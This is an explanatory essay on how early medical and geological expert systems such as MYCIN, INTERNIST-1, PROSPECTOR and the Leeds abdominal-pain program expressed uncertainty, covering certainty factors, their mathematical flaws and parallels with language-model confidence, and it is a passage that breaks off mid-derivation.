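# What early expert systems learned about communicating machine uncertainty to users

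## The early systems and what they showed the user

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge collected from human experts, often written as if-then rules. Researchers began building these programs in the 1960s and 1970s, often for medicine. Medical knowledge is rarely certain, so the builders attached numbers to it to represent the uncertainty. They also had to decide how much of this to show doctors, and in what form, and their choices differed considerably. The same question now arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which also give advice that may be wrong and can show in several ways how far to trust it.

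### Who built them and why

Kulikowski observed in a review of the field that expert medical consultation is scarce and expensive, and that computers offered a way to spread it more widely. A group at Stanford University hoped to do the same for advice on antibiotics. The group included Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student; Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist; and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. They named their program MYCIN after the suffix that many antibiotic names share.

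*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project's own history, describes the problem MYCIN's developers had in mind. A laboratory usually needed a day or two, sometimes more, to identify the organism in a patient's sample. A very sick patient could not wait that long, so the doctor had to choose a drug from early clues. Many doctors chose badly. The history cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients on antibiotics and judged 13 percent of the decisions rational and 66 percent clearly irrational.

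MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each rule has a premise, which lists conditions, and a conclusion. Shortliffe gives this example in *Details of the Consultation System*: if the organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory dye), is spherical and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (.7) that it is a streptococcus. The .7 is a certainty factor (CF), a number from -1 to +1 for how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion, and was supplied by the specialist who contributed the rule. During a consultation, the program worked backward from its goal, a treatment, through the relevant rules and asked the doctor for any facts it lacked.

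### Priors, posteriors and Bayes' theorem

Shortliffe offered certainty factors as an alternative to conditional probability, which other diagnostic programs of the time used. The long argument that followed turns on a few terms. The prior probability of a disease is how probable it is before a given piece of evidence is taken into account, and the posterior probability is how probable it is afterward. Bayes' theorem leads from the first to the second:

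P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | not D) × P(not D)]

D is the disease, F is the finding, and P(D | F) means the probability of D given F.

*Probability, clinical decision making and hypothesis testing*, an article for clinicians, describes a doctor who suspects a rare disease and orders a test. The test is positive in 70 percent of patients with the disease and 2 percent of patients without it. To interpret a positive result, the doctor also needs to know how common the disease is among similar patients. Suppose 1 in 100 has it. Out of 10,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 70 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 198 also test positive. So 70 of the 268 patients who test positive have the disease, which makes the posterior probability 26 percent. If the prior were 10 percent, the posterior would be about 80 percent.

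The test is equally informative in both cases, and only the starting probability differs. Its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, is 70 divided by 2, or 35. A number beside a diagnosis can therefore express a belief (how probable the disease is) or a belief update (how much the evidence changes that probability). The two can differ greatly, and a user who sees only the number cannot tell which one it is.

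### A consultation with MYCIN

Doctors consulted MYCIN by typing answers to its questions at a terminal. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, records a complete session about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. (MYCIN played no part in his actual treatment.)

According to the instructions, the user could add a certainty from 1 to 10 in parentheses after any answer, and an answer without one would count as a 10. The program divided the number by ten to get a certainty factor. Shortliffe explains that it used whole numbers because they made the reply simpler and discouraged users from comparing the number with a probability. In an excerpt printed in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a doctor who was asked where bacteria had entered the body typed "GI (6)", meaning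 the gastrointestinal tract, with some doubt. In the meningitis session, the doctor worked through 43 numbered questions without typing a certainty, so the program treated every answer as certain except for a few entries of "unknown".

The user could type WHY instead of answering a question. Question 35 asked whether the patient had caught meningitis in the hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed the rule behind the question. The rule had five conditions that the patient already met, a sixth that depended on the answer, and a conclusion that named several organisms with a number beside each, such as .75 for E. coli and .5 for Klebsiella. The doctor then typed HOW and the number of one of the five conditions to find out how the program had established that the infection was bacterial. The reply listed seven rules with figures from .19 to .98. Typing WHY repeatedly took the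 user further up the chain of reasoning. In one of van Melle's excerpts, three WHYs lead from a detail of how the laboratory had prepared a blood culture to the possibility that the organism was a contaminant, and then to the choice of organisms that needed treatment.

That excerpt also uses the word "known" in a misleading way. Among the facts "already established", the program listed that the identity of the organism was known. When the user typed HOW, the reply showed that the user had been unsure of the identity and that a rule had then concluded group A streptococcus with a certainty factor of .29. Shortliffe explains that MYCIN counted any value above .2 as known, a threshold the team had set empirically. A doctor who did not type HOW would have read "known" in its ordinary sense.

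The phrases of confidence had an equally mechanical origin. The program stored its rules in the programming language LISP and assembled English sentences from fragments whenever it had to display one. The expert had supplied a number, and the program picked the phrase from the number's size:

| Size of the certainty factor | Phrase on the screen |
|---|---|
| 1 | "It is definite" |
| .8 to just under 1 | "There is strongly suggestive evidence" |
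| .4 to just under .8 | "There is suggestive evidence" |
| below .4 | "There is weakly suggestive evidence" |

For a negative number, the program used the same phrase and negated the verb, as in suggestive evidence (.5) that an organism is *not* the cause. No specialist ever decided that a particular finding deserved the words "strongly suggestive". Rules at .40 and .79 got the same phrase, while a rule at .80 got a different one. The boundaries were also slightly inconsistent, since one of van Melle's excerpts has "weakly suggestive evidence (.4)" where Shortliffe's scheme gives "suggestive". An attentive user could at least check the wording against the number in parentheses.

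All of this appeared in the explanations, but the final advice looked quite different. In the meningitis session, the program listed four organisms that treatment should cover, marked each as resting on clinical evidence only, and recommended doses of two drugs, ampicillin and gentamicin. Neither the list nor the recommendation included a certainty factor or any of the graded phrases. A preamble explained that the list combined very likely organisms with less likely ones that would affect the choice of drug, but no number showed how likely each organism was. The doctor later asked for a comparison with the second-choice treatment, and that comparison placed all four organisms under the heading "most likely". The bloodstream infection case in van Melle's chapter also ends without certainties, listing four organisms and recommending one drug.

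This made some sense, because the doctor had to pick a treatment, and one that covers all four organisms works whichever of them is present. But a doctor who stopped reading there saw a gentamicin dose of 119 milligrams and no figure for how sure the diagnosis was.

The numbers reappeared only if the user asked about them, by typing questions in simple English after the recommendation. When the doctor asked why the program had treated for E. coli, it cited two rules, with .74 beside one and .93 beside the other. In an exchange that van Melle prints, a user asks whether an organism is a streptococcus, and the program replies "No" and lists the candidates: E. coli (.74), bacteroides (.7), Klebsiella pneumoniae (.4) and several with smaller numbers. These figures add up to about 2.5. They cannot be probabilities, because an organism has only one identity. They also break a limit Shortliffe had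 stated in the chapter on the program's design, that the certainty factors of mutually exclusive values could not total more than 1. Nothing on the screen warned the user about either point.

### INTERNIST-1: scores behind the screen

At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built INTERNIST-1 to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. It covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the three ratings the program used. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding should make a doctor consider a disease as its explanation. Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Import, also from 1 to 5, is how much the finding needs explaining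 in any patient. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives a massively enlarged spleen a 5 and loss of appetite a 1. The builders described the ratings as shorthand for judgment, since the medical literature mostly lacked real figures.

The program converted the ratings to points and added them up for each disease.

| Rating | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
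|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | -1 | -2 |
| 2 | +10 | -4 | -6 |
| 3 | +20 | -7 | -10 |
| 4 | +40 | -15 | -20 |
| 5 | +80 | -30 | -40 |

Miller and colleagues print the full profile of alcoholic hepatitis, which can be used to score an imaginary patient. The patient has spider-like blood vessels on the skin (evoking strength 2), jaundice (1) and fever (0), which add 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 points to the disease's score. The patient's normal appetite subtracts 15 points because loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease. A massively enlarged spleen, which the profile does not include, subtracts another 40. The total is -40.

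That figure has meaning only relative to the scores of competing diseases. The program settled on the leading diagnosis when it scored at least 90 points above its nearest competitor. The builders chose 90 because it slightly exceeds the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease on its own. A disease also received bonus points for a known link to a diagnosis the program had already made.

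In the published sessions, the user saw a ranked list of diseases without scores. In *Internist-I transcript*, Pople (1982) annotates a session about a man with fever, jaundice and signs of kidney trouble. At each stage the program printed the findings it was setting aside, the findings it was trying to explain, and a keyword with a list of diseases. RULEOUT meant five or more serious contenders, DISCRIMINATE meant two to four, and PURSUING meant that one disease was ahead but not yet by enough. CONCLUDE announced a diagnosis. These keywords described the program's next step, but they were also the user's main clue to how close it was to a diagnosis. In Pople's session the program moved from five possible liver diseases to a choice between two illnesses that affect the whole body, and then, after a positive blood test, to a conclusion of leptospirosis, an infection people catch from animals.

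The keywords could mislead in two ways. First, a disease could drop off the list without being ruled out. Pople notes that this happened to one form of cirrhosis early in the session, when its score fell below the threshold for display. Second, CONCLUDE did not always mean the evidence was equally strong. The program printed it when one diagnosis clearly outscored the others, but also when no useful questions remained and it had relaxed its criteria. In Miller and colleagues' sample case, the user had no spinal fluid result to give, and the program still concluded hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure.

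INTERNIST-1 could also leave a diagnosis open. If it ran out of questions and no disease was far enough ahead, it listed the candidates in order of score and displayed a statement that it could not decide among them. MYCIN's closing advice never expressed doubt that plainly.

Even people close to the project were puzzled by what the ratings meant. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller set out two probabilistic readings of evoking strength, one based on its definition and the other on its use in the scoring, and ran an experiment to test whether either was valid. The two readings might differ because evoking strength is defined as how far a finding points to one disease among all its possible causes, which sounds like a posterior probability, while the scoring adds the points to a running total, which is how one would treat a belief update.

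### PROSPECTOR's scale and the Leeds percentages

SRI, a research institute in California, developed PROSPECTOR for geologists. The program represented models of ore deposits as networks of inference rules (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, *PROSPECTOR*, 1978). The user answered its questions with a number from -5 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true), and the program reported its conclusions on the same scale.

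PROSPECTOR's certainty scale ran from -5 to 5 and resembled MYCIN's, but each score stood for a probability. A 5 meant a probability of 1, a -5 meant a probability of 0, and a 0 meant the prior probability, with scores in between interpolated linearly. A 2.5 therefore meant 55 percent for a hypothesis with a prior of 10 percent, and 75 percent for one with a prior of 50 percent. The geologist could tell from the score whether the evidence favored the hypothesis, but could not recover the probability without knowing the prior. A later and simpler version, muPROSPECTOR, dropped the scale for answers and accepted only yes or no.

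Of the early systems, the Leeds program has the output that needs the least explanation. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, a survey, dates it to 1971 and calls it AAPhelp. F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at Leeds University built it for patients with acute abdominal pain, where the pressing question is often whether to operate for appendicitis. They used earlier patients' records to find how common each diagnosis was and how often each symptom occurred with it. For a new patient, the program multiplied the prior probability of each diagnosis by the probabilities of the patient's findings under that diagnosis, then scaled the results to add up to 100 percent. The doctor saw a short list of diagnoses with a percentage for each.

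This method relies on two assumptions that users cannot see in the percentages. It treats the findings as conditionally independent, meaning that once the diagnosis is known, knowing one finding does not help predict another. If two symptoms usually occur together, the program in effect counts the same evidence twice. It also assumes that the patient has one of the diagnoses on the list, because the percentages have to add up to 100 whatever is wrong. *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician* (Hall and Round, 1990) nevertheless recommended the theorem to doctors because it makes the assumptions of diagnosis explicit to anyone who examines it.

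Percentages also have the advantage that anyone can check them against results. If the program gives each patient in a large group a 90 percent chance of appendicitis, about 90 in 100 of them should turn out to have it. This agreement between stated confidence and results is called calibration. "Suggestive evidence (.7)" and a lead of 90 points can't be tested this directly until somebody decides what share of cases each should correspond to.

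### How a language model can convey uncertainty

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without rules from specialists or a table that turns numbers into phrases. Signs of its uncertainty can come from several places, and most users see only some of them.

Token probabilities are the closest thing to the internal numbers of the older programs. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06 (the figures are invented). Chatbots do not normally display these probabilities, though some companies give programmers access to them. They also measure how likely a particular wording is, rather than how likely the answer is to be true. If a model could express one correct answer in three ways, the probability is divided among the three versions.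 For a long answer, the product of the token probabilities is tiny even when every word is true.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that a system gives the user to indicate its certainty. MYCIN printed the same numbers it used in its calculations. A chatbot asked for a percentage might answer "about 80 percent", but it generates that figure as text, and nothing in how a language model works forces the figure to match the token probabilities or anything else inside the model. Hedging phrases such as "probably" or "I may be mistaken" have the same limitation. In MYCIN, "strongly suggestive" always meant .8 or more, but a language model learns its hedges from training text and human feedback, and its use of "likely" has no fixed range.

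Measuring agreement across repeated answers takes more work. Software asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers agree in meaning. Nine matching answers out of ten suggest more confidence than four. The user of an ordinary chatbot sees only one answer and can't tell whether others would have matched it. Matching answers can also be wrong, since a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time.

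Finally, a model can respond that it does not know or refer the user to a doctor instead of answering. INTERNIST-1's unresolved list is the closest early parallel, but it still gave the doctor the candidates in order. A refusal is harder to interpret because it may reflect doubt about the facts or a company's rules about medical or dangerous topics. If it comes from the rules, the user can't tell from it whether the model would have been right.

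## Design records: how MYCIN's certainty factor was defined and combined

MYCIN's builders documented the certainty factor in detail. Shortliffe and Buchanan set out the theory in a 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. The project's later history includes their second thoughts and a week of emails in which the team argued about what the numbers meant. These documents show what the builders intended and what the specialists put into the numbers. They show much less about how doctors interpreted them, since none describes a test in which doctors read a certainty factor and explained what they thought it meant.

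### Why the team set probability aside

According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the project's history, the specialists used phrases such as "lends credence to" to describe what a finding implied. The team first planned to give each rule a weight between 0 and 1 and to combine the weights by Bayes' theorem.

That plan needed numbers nobody had: for every organism, a prior probability and the probability of each finding in patients infected with it. If some findings tend to occur together, the program would also have needed figures for the combinations, and ten yes-or-no findings can combine in 1,024 ways. A treatment program also has to weigh the harms and benefits of each outcome. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the history's closing chapter, concedes that keeping all these quantities separate would have made good theoretical sense, but the team could not get that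 many numbers from its specialists.

*The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999), a commentary on the 1975 paper, objected to that paper's claim that the Bayesian approach becomes unworkable in any realistic system. The Leeds program, built by de Dombal's group, had used Bayes' theorem with 55 findings. But the group had patient records to count and a short list of diagnoses, while MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list.

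The team also wanted each rule to stand alone. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking specialists to tell the programmers everything they knew was useless, because the specialists were not used to analyzing their own reasoning. The programmers succeeded by discussing difficult patients with them and collecting one inference at a time, which the specialist could then read and criticize as a separate rule. Probabilities are awkward to collect this way. If one rule gives streptococcus a probability of .7 and another gives it .4, the program can't work out from those numbers alone what to conclude about a patient who meets the conditions of both. The team needed numbers that a specialist could supply one rule at a time and the program could then combine.

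The third reason came from a conversation with a specialist about the streptococcus rule, which the specialist endorsed at a strength of .7. If .7 is a probability, the probability that the organism is something else must be .3. The specialist rejected this because the findings were evidence for streptococcus and not at all against it. Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that the .7 was not a probability and that support for and against a hypothesis needed separate measures.

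The specialist's objection can be read more simply as saying that a belief update that favors streptococcus can't also favor its absence. The remaining 30 percent is a belief, not an update. It is what is left of the earlier doubt once the findings are in. Probability theory already has measures of updates, such as the likelihood ratio, so the objection did not by itself require a new theory. The certainty factor was consistent with the objection, though. Shortliffe notes that a certainty factor of .7 for a hypothesis is automatically -.7 for its opposite.

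Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked the team early on whether it was modeling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. The team answered that it was doing neither, and that it wanted a program that reached good decisions and that physicians could follow. Suppes also urged Shortliffe to relate certainty factors to ordinary probability, which led to their formal definition.

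### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

The definition starts from two quantities, a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD). With h for the hypothesis and e for the evidence:

MB = [P(h | e) - P(h)] / [1 - P(h)], if the evidence raises the probability, and otherwise 0

MD = [P(h) - P(h | e)] / P(h), if the evidence lowers the probability, and otherwise 0

CF = MB - MD

The measure of belief is the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 20 percent, which leaves 80 points of doubt. A finding that raises the probability to 44 percent removes 24 of those 80 points, so the measure of belief is .3. The measure of disbelief is the share of the existing probability that the evidence removes. A finding that lowers the same hypothesis from 20 percent to 18 percent removes 2 of the 20 points, so the measure of disbelief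 is .1. For a single piece of evidence, one of the two measures is always zero.

By this definition a certainty factor is an update to a belief, so the same value can lead to very different beliefs. A CF of .7 takes a hypothesis from 1 percent to about 70 percent, or from 50 percent to 85 percent. When the prior is small, as in the first case, the CF nearly equals the posterior probability. The team relied on this to leave priors out, reasoning that when many organisms are possible, each has a low prior. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50 percent. MYCIN used the same arithmetic for both kinds of question, so reading a .7 as a probability could be about right for an organism's identity but well off for a yes-or-no conclusion.

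In practice, the team calculated certainty factors from these formulas only for a few rules based on published statistics. The 1975 paper describes asking specialists how certain they were of a conclusion on a scale from 1 to 10 and dividing the answer by ten. *Major Lessons from This Work* says the team in effect asked how much more strongly the specialist believed the conclusion after learning that the premises were true. A specialist would most naturally answer the first question with how strongly they believed the conclusion, and the second with how much that belief had changed. These answers could reasonably differ, and it is unclear which question the specialists thought they were answering.

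### Combining the numbers

When two rules support the same hypothesis with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 - x). Rules of .3 and .2 give .3 + .2 × .7 = .44. In the example above, the first rule raises the probability from 20 to 44 percent, leaving 56 points of doubt. The second removes a fifth of that, or 11.2 points, which raises the probability to 55.2 percent. Together the two rules remove 35.2 of the original 80 points of doubt, a share of .44. The order of the rules makes no difference, but the calculation assumes that the second finding removes the same share of doubt whatever the first one was.

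MYCIN used the same formula to total the evidence against a hypothesis, then subtracted that total from the total in favor. If a third rule contributes -.1, the result is .44 - .1 = .34.

The subtraction caused trouble when many rules supported the same conclusion. Eight or nine supporting rules with values between .4 and .8 bring the measure of belief to about .999. One opposing rule at -.8 then reduces the certainty factor to .199. MYCIN treated anything up to .2 as not known, so a single contrary finding could cancel any number of supporting ones, which occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions. Van Melle therefore changed the formula for values of opposite sign to (x + y) / (1 - m), where m is the smaller of the two absolute values. The change took effect in about 1977.

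| Combined support | Opposing rule | Original result | Revised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| .44 | -.1 | .34 | about .38 |
| .55 | -.5 | .05 | .10 |
| .999 | -.8 | .199 | .995 |

The builders also revised the formula so that the program could store one running total for each hypothesis instead of two. In the bottom row, the revision moved the result from "not known" to near certainty for the same nine or ten findings about the same patient. The builders had no outside standard for the right answer and changed the rule because .199 looked wrong to them.

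When a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the lowest of their certainties by the rule's own certainty factor, because a conclusion cannot be more certain than the facts it rests on. Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain (1), fairly sure that the organism is spherical (.8) and less sure that it grows in chains (.6). The lowest value is .6, so the .7 rule for streptococcus contributes .6 × .7 = .42.

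The result could also depend on how the rules were written. MYCIN did not normally allow a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D", so rule writers split it into three. If a specialist would have given the single rule a .5, and each of the three rules gets a .5, D ends up with .875 for a patient who meets all three conditions. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team noticed the problem in the mid-1970s and could easily have fixed it, but never saw a clear need. The team also knew that weak evidence adds up quickly under the formula. Ten rules of .1 produce .65, and ten rules of .3 produce .97. The team considered ways to reduce this effect but built none, because the problem never became serious with infectious diseases.

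### The .2 threshold and the choice of organisms

The threshold was not part of the theory, and the 1975 paper omits it. The builders added it to save the doctor from needless questions. If a rule's first condition had only slight support, the conclusion would be weak at best, and asking about the other conditions would waste time. A very sick patient also shows a little evidence for almost every disease, so the threshold helped keep the program from treating for all of them. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the threshold's value arbitrary.

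A one-point difference in the certainty a user typed could determine whether a rule contributed anything. Shortliffe gives the example of a doctor who is asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs and includes "chains (3)" in the reply. If the other two conditions of the streptococcus rule are certain, the rule contributes .3 × .7 = .21, just enough for the program to count streptococcus as known. If the doctor had typed a 2 instead, the program would have treated the condition as false, and the rule would have contributed nothing.

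At the end of the diagnosis, the program had to decide which organisms to treat. The 1975 version ranked them by certainty factor and selected from the top until its selections accounted for nine tenths of the total. If four organisms had certainty factors of .50, .35, .10 and .05, the first two would total .85, so the program would also include the third. By 1979 it cut the list at the largest gap instead, which in this example falls after the second organism. Both methods depend only on how the certainty factors compare with one another, not on what any one of them means, which may be why the program could give sensible advice even though nobody could define the numbers exactly.

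### What rule writers put into the number

The team counted the certainty factors in its rules and found that they clustered around .8 and .2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that experts concentrated on a few strong associations and many weak ones. It adds that .8 may have felt less binding than .9, and that .2 was the lowest value that would get a conclusion past the threshold. By Shortliffe's definition, however, a value had to exceed .2, so a single rule at exactly .2 would have fallen short. If the threshold does explain the choice of .2, many of those values reflect how the program worked as much as the strength of the medical evidence. Negative values were rare, which the builders attributed to a natural habit of stating evidence positively.

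Some certainty factors also included the danger of missing an organism. One rule suggested treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics, but left out several other organisms that can infect burns. The specialists had given *Pseudomonas* extra weight to make sure the program considered it when choosing drugs.

A rule about skin lesions shows how hard it can be to tell danger and likelihood apart. If *Pseudomonas* is already suspected in the blood and the patient has a certain kind of lesion, the rule concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for *Pseudomonas*. In Shortliffe's account, the expert behind the rule said the lesions would increase the *belief* that the organism was *Pseudomonas*. The later history uses a nearly identical rule as an example of greater *importance*. *The Evolution of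 MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that rules of this type let the team allow for the risk of leaving an infection untreated, but the doctor saw only the word "evidence".

The certainty factor also reflected the specialist's doubt about the rule itself. A .2 could mean either that the premises raised the probability by a fairly exact 20 percent or that the specialist thought there was some connection but was only 20 percent sure of it. Some specialists could have said that they were 90 percent certain a connection had a strength of .5, but the program had no way to record the 90 percent.

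MYCIN's rules for choosing drugs contained another kind of number that looked the same on the screen, a decimal in parentheses. For *Pseudomonas*, for example, they listed gentamicin (.96) and carbenicillin (.65). These were real frequencies from Stanford's microbiology laboratory, the share of samples in which the drug worked against the organism in a test tube. A doctor could check the .96 against laboratory records, but there was nothing to check the lesion rule's .8 against.

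### The 1976 dispute over small numbers

By early 1976 the team had its own doubts about the model. In January, Shortliffe circulated a memo that outlined five alternatives and recommended seriously considering one that used prior probabilities. He also admitted that the rules often violated the requirement that certainty factors for mutually exclusive hypotheses total no more than 1. The team did not adopt the alternative, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program was performing well. Some members also preferred to ask specialists for one number per rule.

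The question became practical in February because Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them values of .05, .1 and .15, all below the threshold. Each rule recorded a small clinical clue, and the clues were supposed to add up. Two rules at .1 combine to give .19, too little for the program to consider an organism further. It takes three rules at .1, which give .27, or five at .05.

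Carli Scott, a member of the team, summarized a meeting on the subject for the others. According to her, Yu first adjusted his numbers until they worked with the threshold and the combining formula, then used the resulting scale to assign later values. When he disliked the program's answer, he looked for missing medical information instead of changing the values. Scott saw nothing unusual in steps of .05, since the older rules already had values such as .25 and .3. But under Yu's method, a .1 partly reflected MYCIN's arithmetic, because it meant that three such clues, but not two, should be enough to meet the threshold.

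Bruce Buchanan agreed that the numbers needed firm reference points and did not doubt that Yu's rules worked, but he worried that Yu was tying them to a combining formula that the team hoped to replace soon. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, had a more basic objection. He had found that fairly large changes to a number above .2 made no difference to which rules succeeded, while small differences below .2 decided the outcome, and people had the least sense of what numbers in that lower range meant. He also could not see how something could be evidence if the program classed it as not known.

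Jan Aikins, another member, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without upsetting Yu's system. She also doubted that medical science was exact enough to justify ever finer steps. A Stanford specialist had told her that infectious disease experts on the East Coast would probably not agree with Stanford's numbers. She worried that if the team defined its certainty factors rigorously, it would invite disagreement, and doctors elsewhere might refuse to use the program. She preferred to think of the number as a "commonsense referent" that gave people who read and wrote the rules a rough idea of how valid each one was.

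Yu replied that inviting disagreement was the advantage. The program's advice affected human lives, so the team needed to know if a doctor on the East Coast had data that contradicted a number. Outside experts could criticize a number only if it had a definite meaning. The meningitis rules came with guidelines, so a doctor in Boston would find them easier to extend than the older rules. When Aikins raised the time all this would take, Yu cited the passage in Matthew about the man who built his house on rock and the man who built his on sand.

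Yu had the stronger argument for readers. Nobody can correct a number without knowing what would make it wrong, and a vague number can hide a disagreement between two experts. He also saw that Aikins's position depended on Shortliffe's claim that physicians would probably agree fairly closely on MYCIN's numbers, and he accepted that his own precision would be unnecessary if this were true. The team could easily have tested the claim by giving a few physicians the same rules and comparing their answers, but there is no plan to do so in the team's messages. Aikins was right, however, about the work Yu's precision would require. Yu's scale covered meningitis, where almost every rule concluded that some organism needed treatment. Buchanan pointed out that the older rules drew conclusions about many different things, which made it harder to define "weakly suggestive" for all of them.

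Clancey followed up with a memo about an imaginary program that decides whether to carry an umbrella. It has three rules. A forecast with a 20 percent chance of rain supports rain at .1, and so do heavy clouds. Summer counts against rain at -.9. Each rule seemed valid to Clancey by itself. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula gives .19 - .9 = -.71, a firm prediction of dry weather. Clancey's own judgment was +.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer, when he expected neither. Van Melle's later revision of the formula would have made the answer worse, at about -.88. Clancey concluded that rules that look independent may not be, and that a rule writer has to consider what each combination of findings would mean. He withdrew his complaint that small values were a special problem, but still wondered how evidence too weak to support a conclusion could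 be definite enough to sort into three grades.

Shortliffe suggested that the meningitis rules should distinguish which organism was present from which organisms treatment should cover. Scott wanted to try it, and Buchanan asked for it as soon as possible. The change would have separated likelihood from stakes in at least one part of the program. But *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' retrospective, still describes the certainty factor as a mixture of likelihood and stakes, perhaps better understood as a measure of how important it is to act on a conclusion than as a measure of belief.

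By then they had also accepted that their attempt to justify the certainty factor by probability theory was flawed. They regarded the scheme as a set of practical shortcuts that could sort hypotheses into roughly four groups, with high, medium, low or no support. They warned that the order within a group depended too much on subjective numbers and the combining formula to be treated as precise, but MYCIN's users were not given this warning.

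## Mathematical analysis: what was wrong with certainty factors

Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 paper presented the certainty factor as an alternative to probability theory. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) showed that much of it was probability theory with unstated assumptions. Other critics found further faults over the next two decades. Several of these faults matter to a doctor who sees "suggestive evidence (.7)" on a screen and wants to know how probable the conclusion is.

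### Hidden assumptions and wrong rankings

Adams found that Bayes' theorem yields MYCIN's formula for combining supporting evidence, provided that the findings are independent of each other in three groups: all patients, patients with the disease and patients without it. These conditions limit the numbers a specialist can consistently give. Suppose 1 patient in 11 has the disease, and the first finding has a measure of belief of .7. That finding raises the probability eightfold, from 1/11 to 8/11. Under Adams's conditions, a second finding multiplies the probability again, by at most 11/8 because the result can't exceed 1. By itself, the second finding could therefore raise the probability from 1/11 to no more than 1/8, which is a measure of belief of .0375 (Adams prints .035). A specialist who considered the second finding separately might easily have given it .5, and MYCIN would have accepted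 the number.

Two useful clues to the same disease can't meet all three conditions. Influenza, for example, makes both fever and cough more common. Even if the two symptoms are unrelated among people with influenza and among people without it, they are correlated in the whole population, because people with a fever are more likely to have influenza and therefore more likely to have a cough.

Adams also objected to using certainty factors to rank hypotheses, because a less probable hypothesis can rank higher. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80 to 90 percent and another from 20 to 80 percent. The evidence removes 10 of the 20 points of doubt about the first, for a certainty factor of .5, and 60 of the 80 points about the second, for a certainty factor of .75.

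The probabilities of Adams's two hypotheses add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be rival identities for one organism, but rivals can be misranked in the same way. A candidate whose probability rises from 45 to 50 percent gets a certainty factor of .09, while one that rises from 20 to 45 percent gets .31, though it is still less probable. A doctor reading one of MYCIN's lists of candidates would naturally take the top one as the most probable. Adams noted that the ranking would match the order of probability if all the hypotheses had the same prior probability, but some bacteria cause far more infections than others.

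Adams accepted that MYCIN gave good advice anyway, probably because its reasoning chains were short and its hypotheses simple. But Adams warned that the model would do worse in many other fields.

In *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, Van der Gaag (1988) later checked the model formula by formula and found that some parts agree with its probabilistic definition and others do not. She also noticed that the 1975 paper used the same symbols for the value that the definition would give if all the probabilities were known and for the approximation that the program calculated from its rules. MYCIN's users faced the same ambiguity, since a .7 from a specialist looked just like one that the program had calculated.

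### A definition at odds with the arithmetic

David Heckerman arrived at Stanford in the early 1980s after six years of physics and was surprised to hear the claim that certainty factors measured uncertainty better than probability did. In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) recalls being a teaching assistant on Shortliffe's course in early 1985, hearing Shortliffe explain the model, and wondering whether a certainty factor might be a likelihood ratio on a different scale. Heckerman tried the idea that night and found that it worked.

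The paper that followed, Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), shows that the definition of certainty factors contradicts the formula for combining them. For example, a hypothesis might have a prior probability of 40 percent, a supporting finding with a certainty factor of .7, and an opposing finding with a certainty factor of -.5. By the definition, the supporting finding raises the probability to 82 percent, and the opposing one then halves it to 41 percent. In the reverse order, the opposing finding lowers the probability to 20 percent, and the supporting one then raises it to 76 percent. The order in which a doctor reads two test results should not matter, and it doesn't in MYCIN's revised combining formula, which always gives (.7 - .5) / (1 - .5) = .4. But by the definition, a certainty factor of .4 would raise the probability from 40 percent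 to 64 percent, not to 41 or 76 percent.

Heckerman kept the requirements for combining evidence and changed the definition. The new definition uses odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is odds of .25. If L is the likelihood ratio of a finding, Bayes' theorem becomes

odds after the finding = L × odds before it

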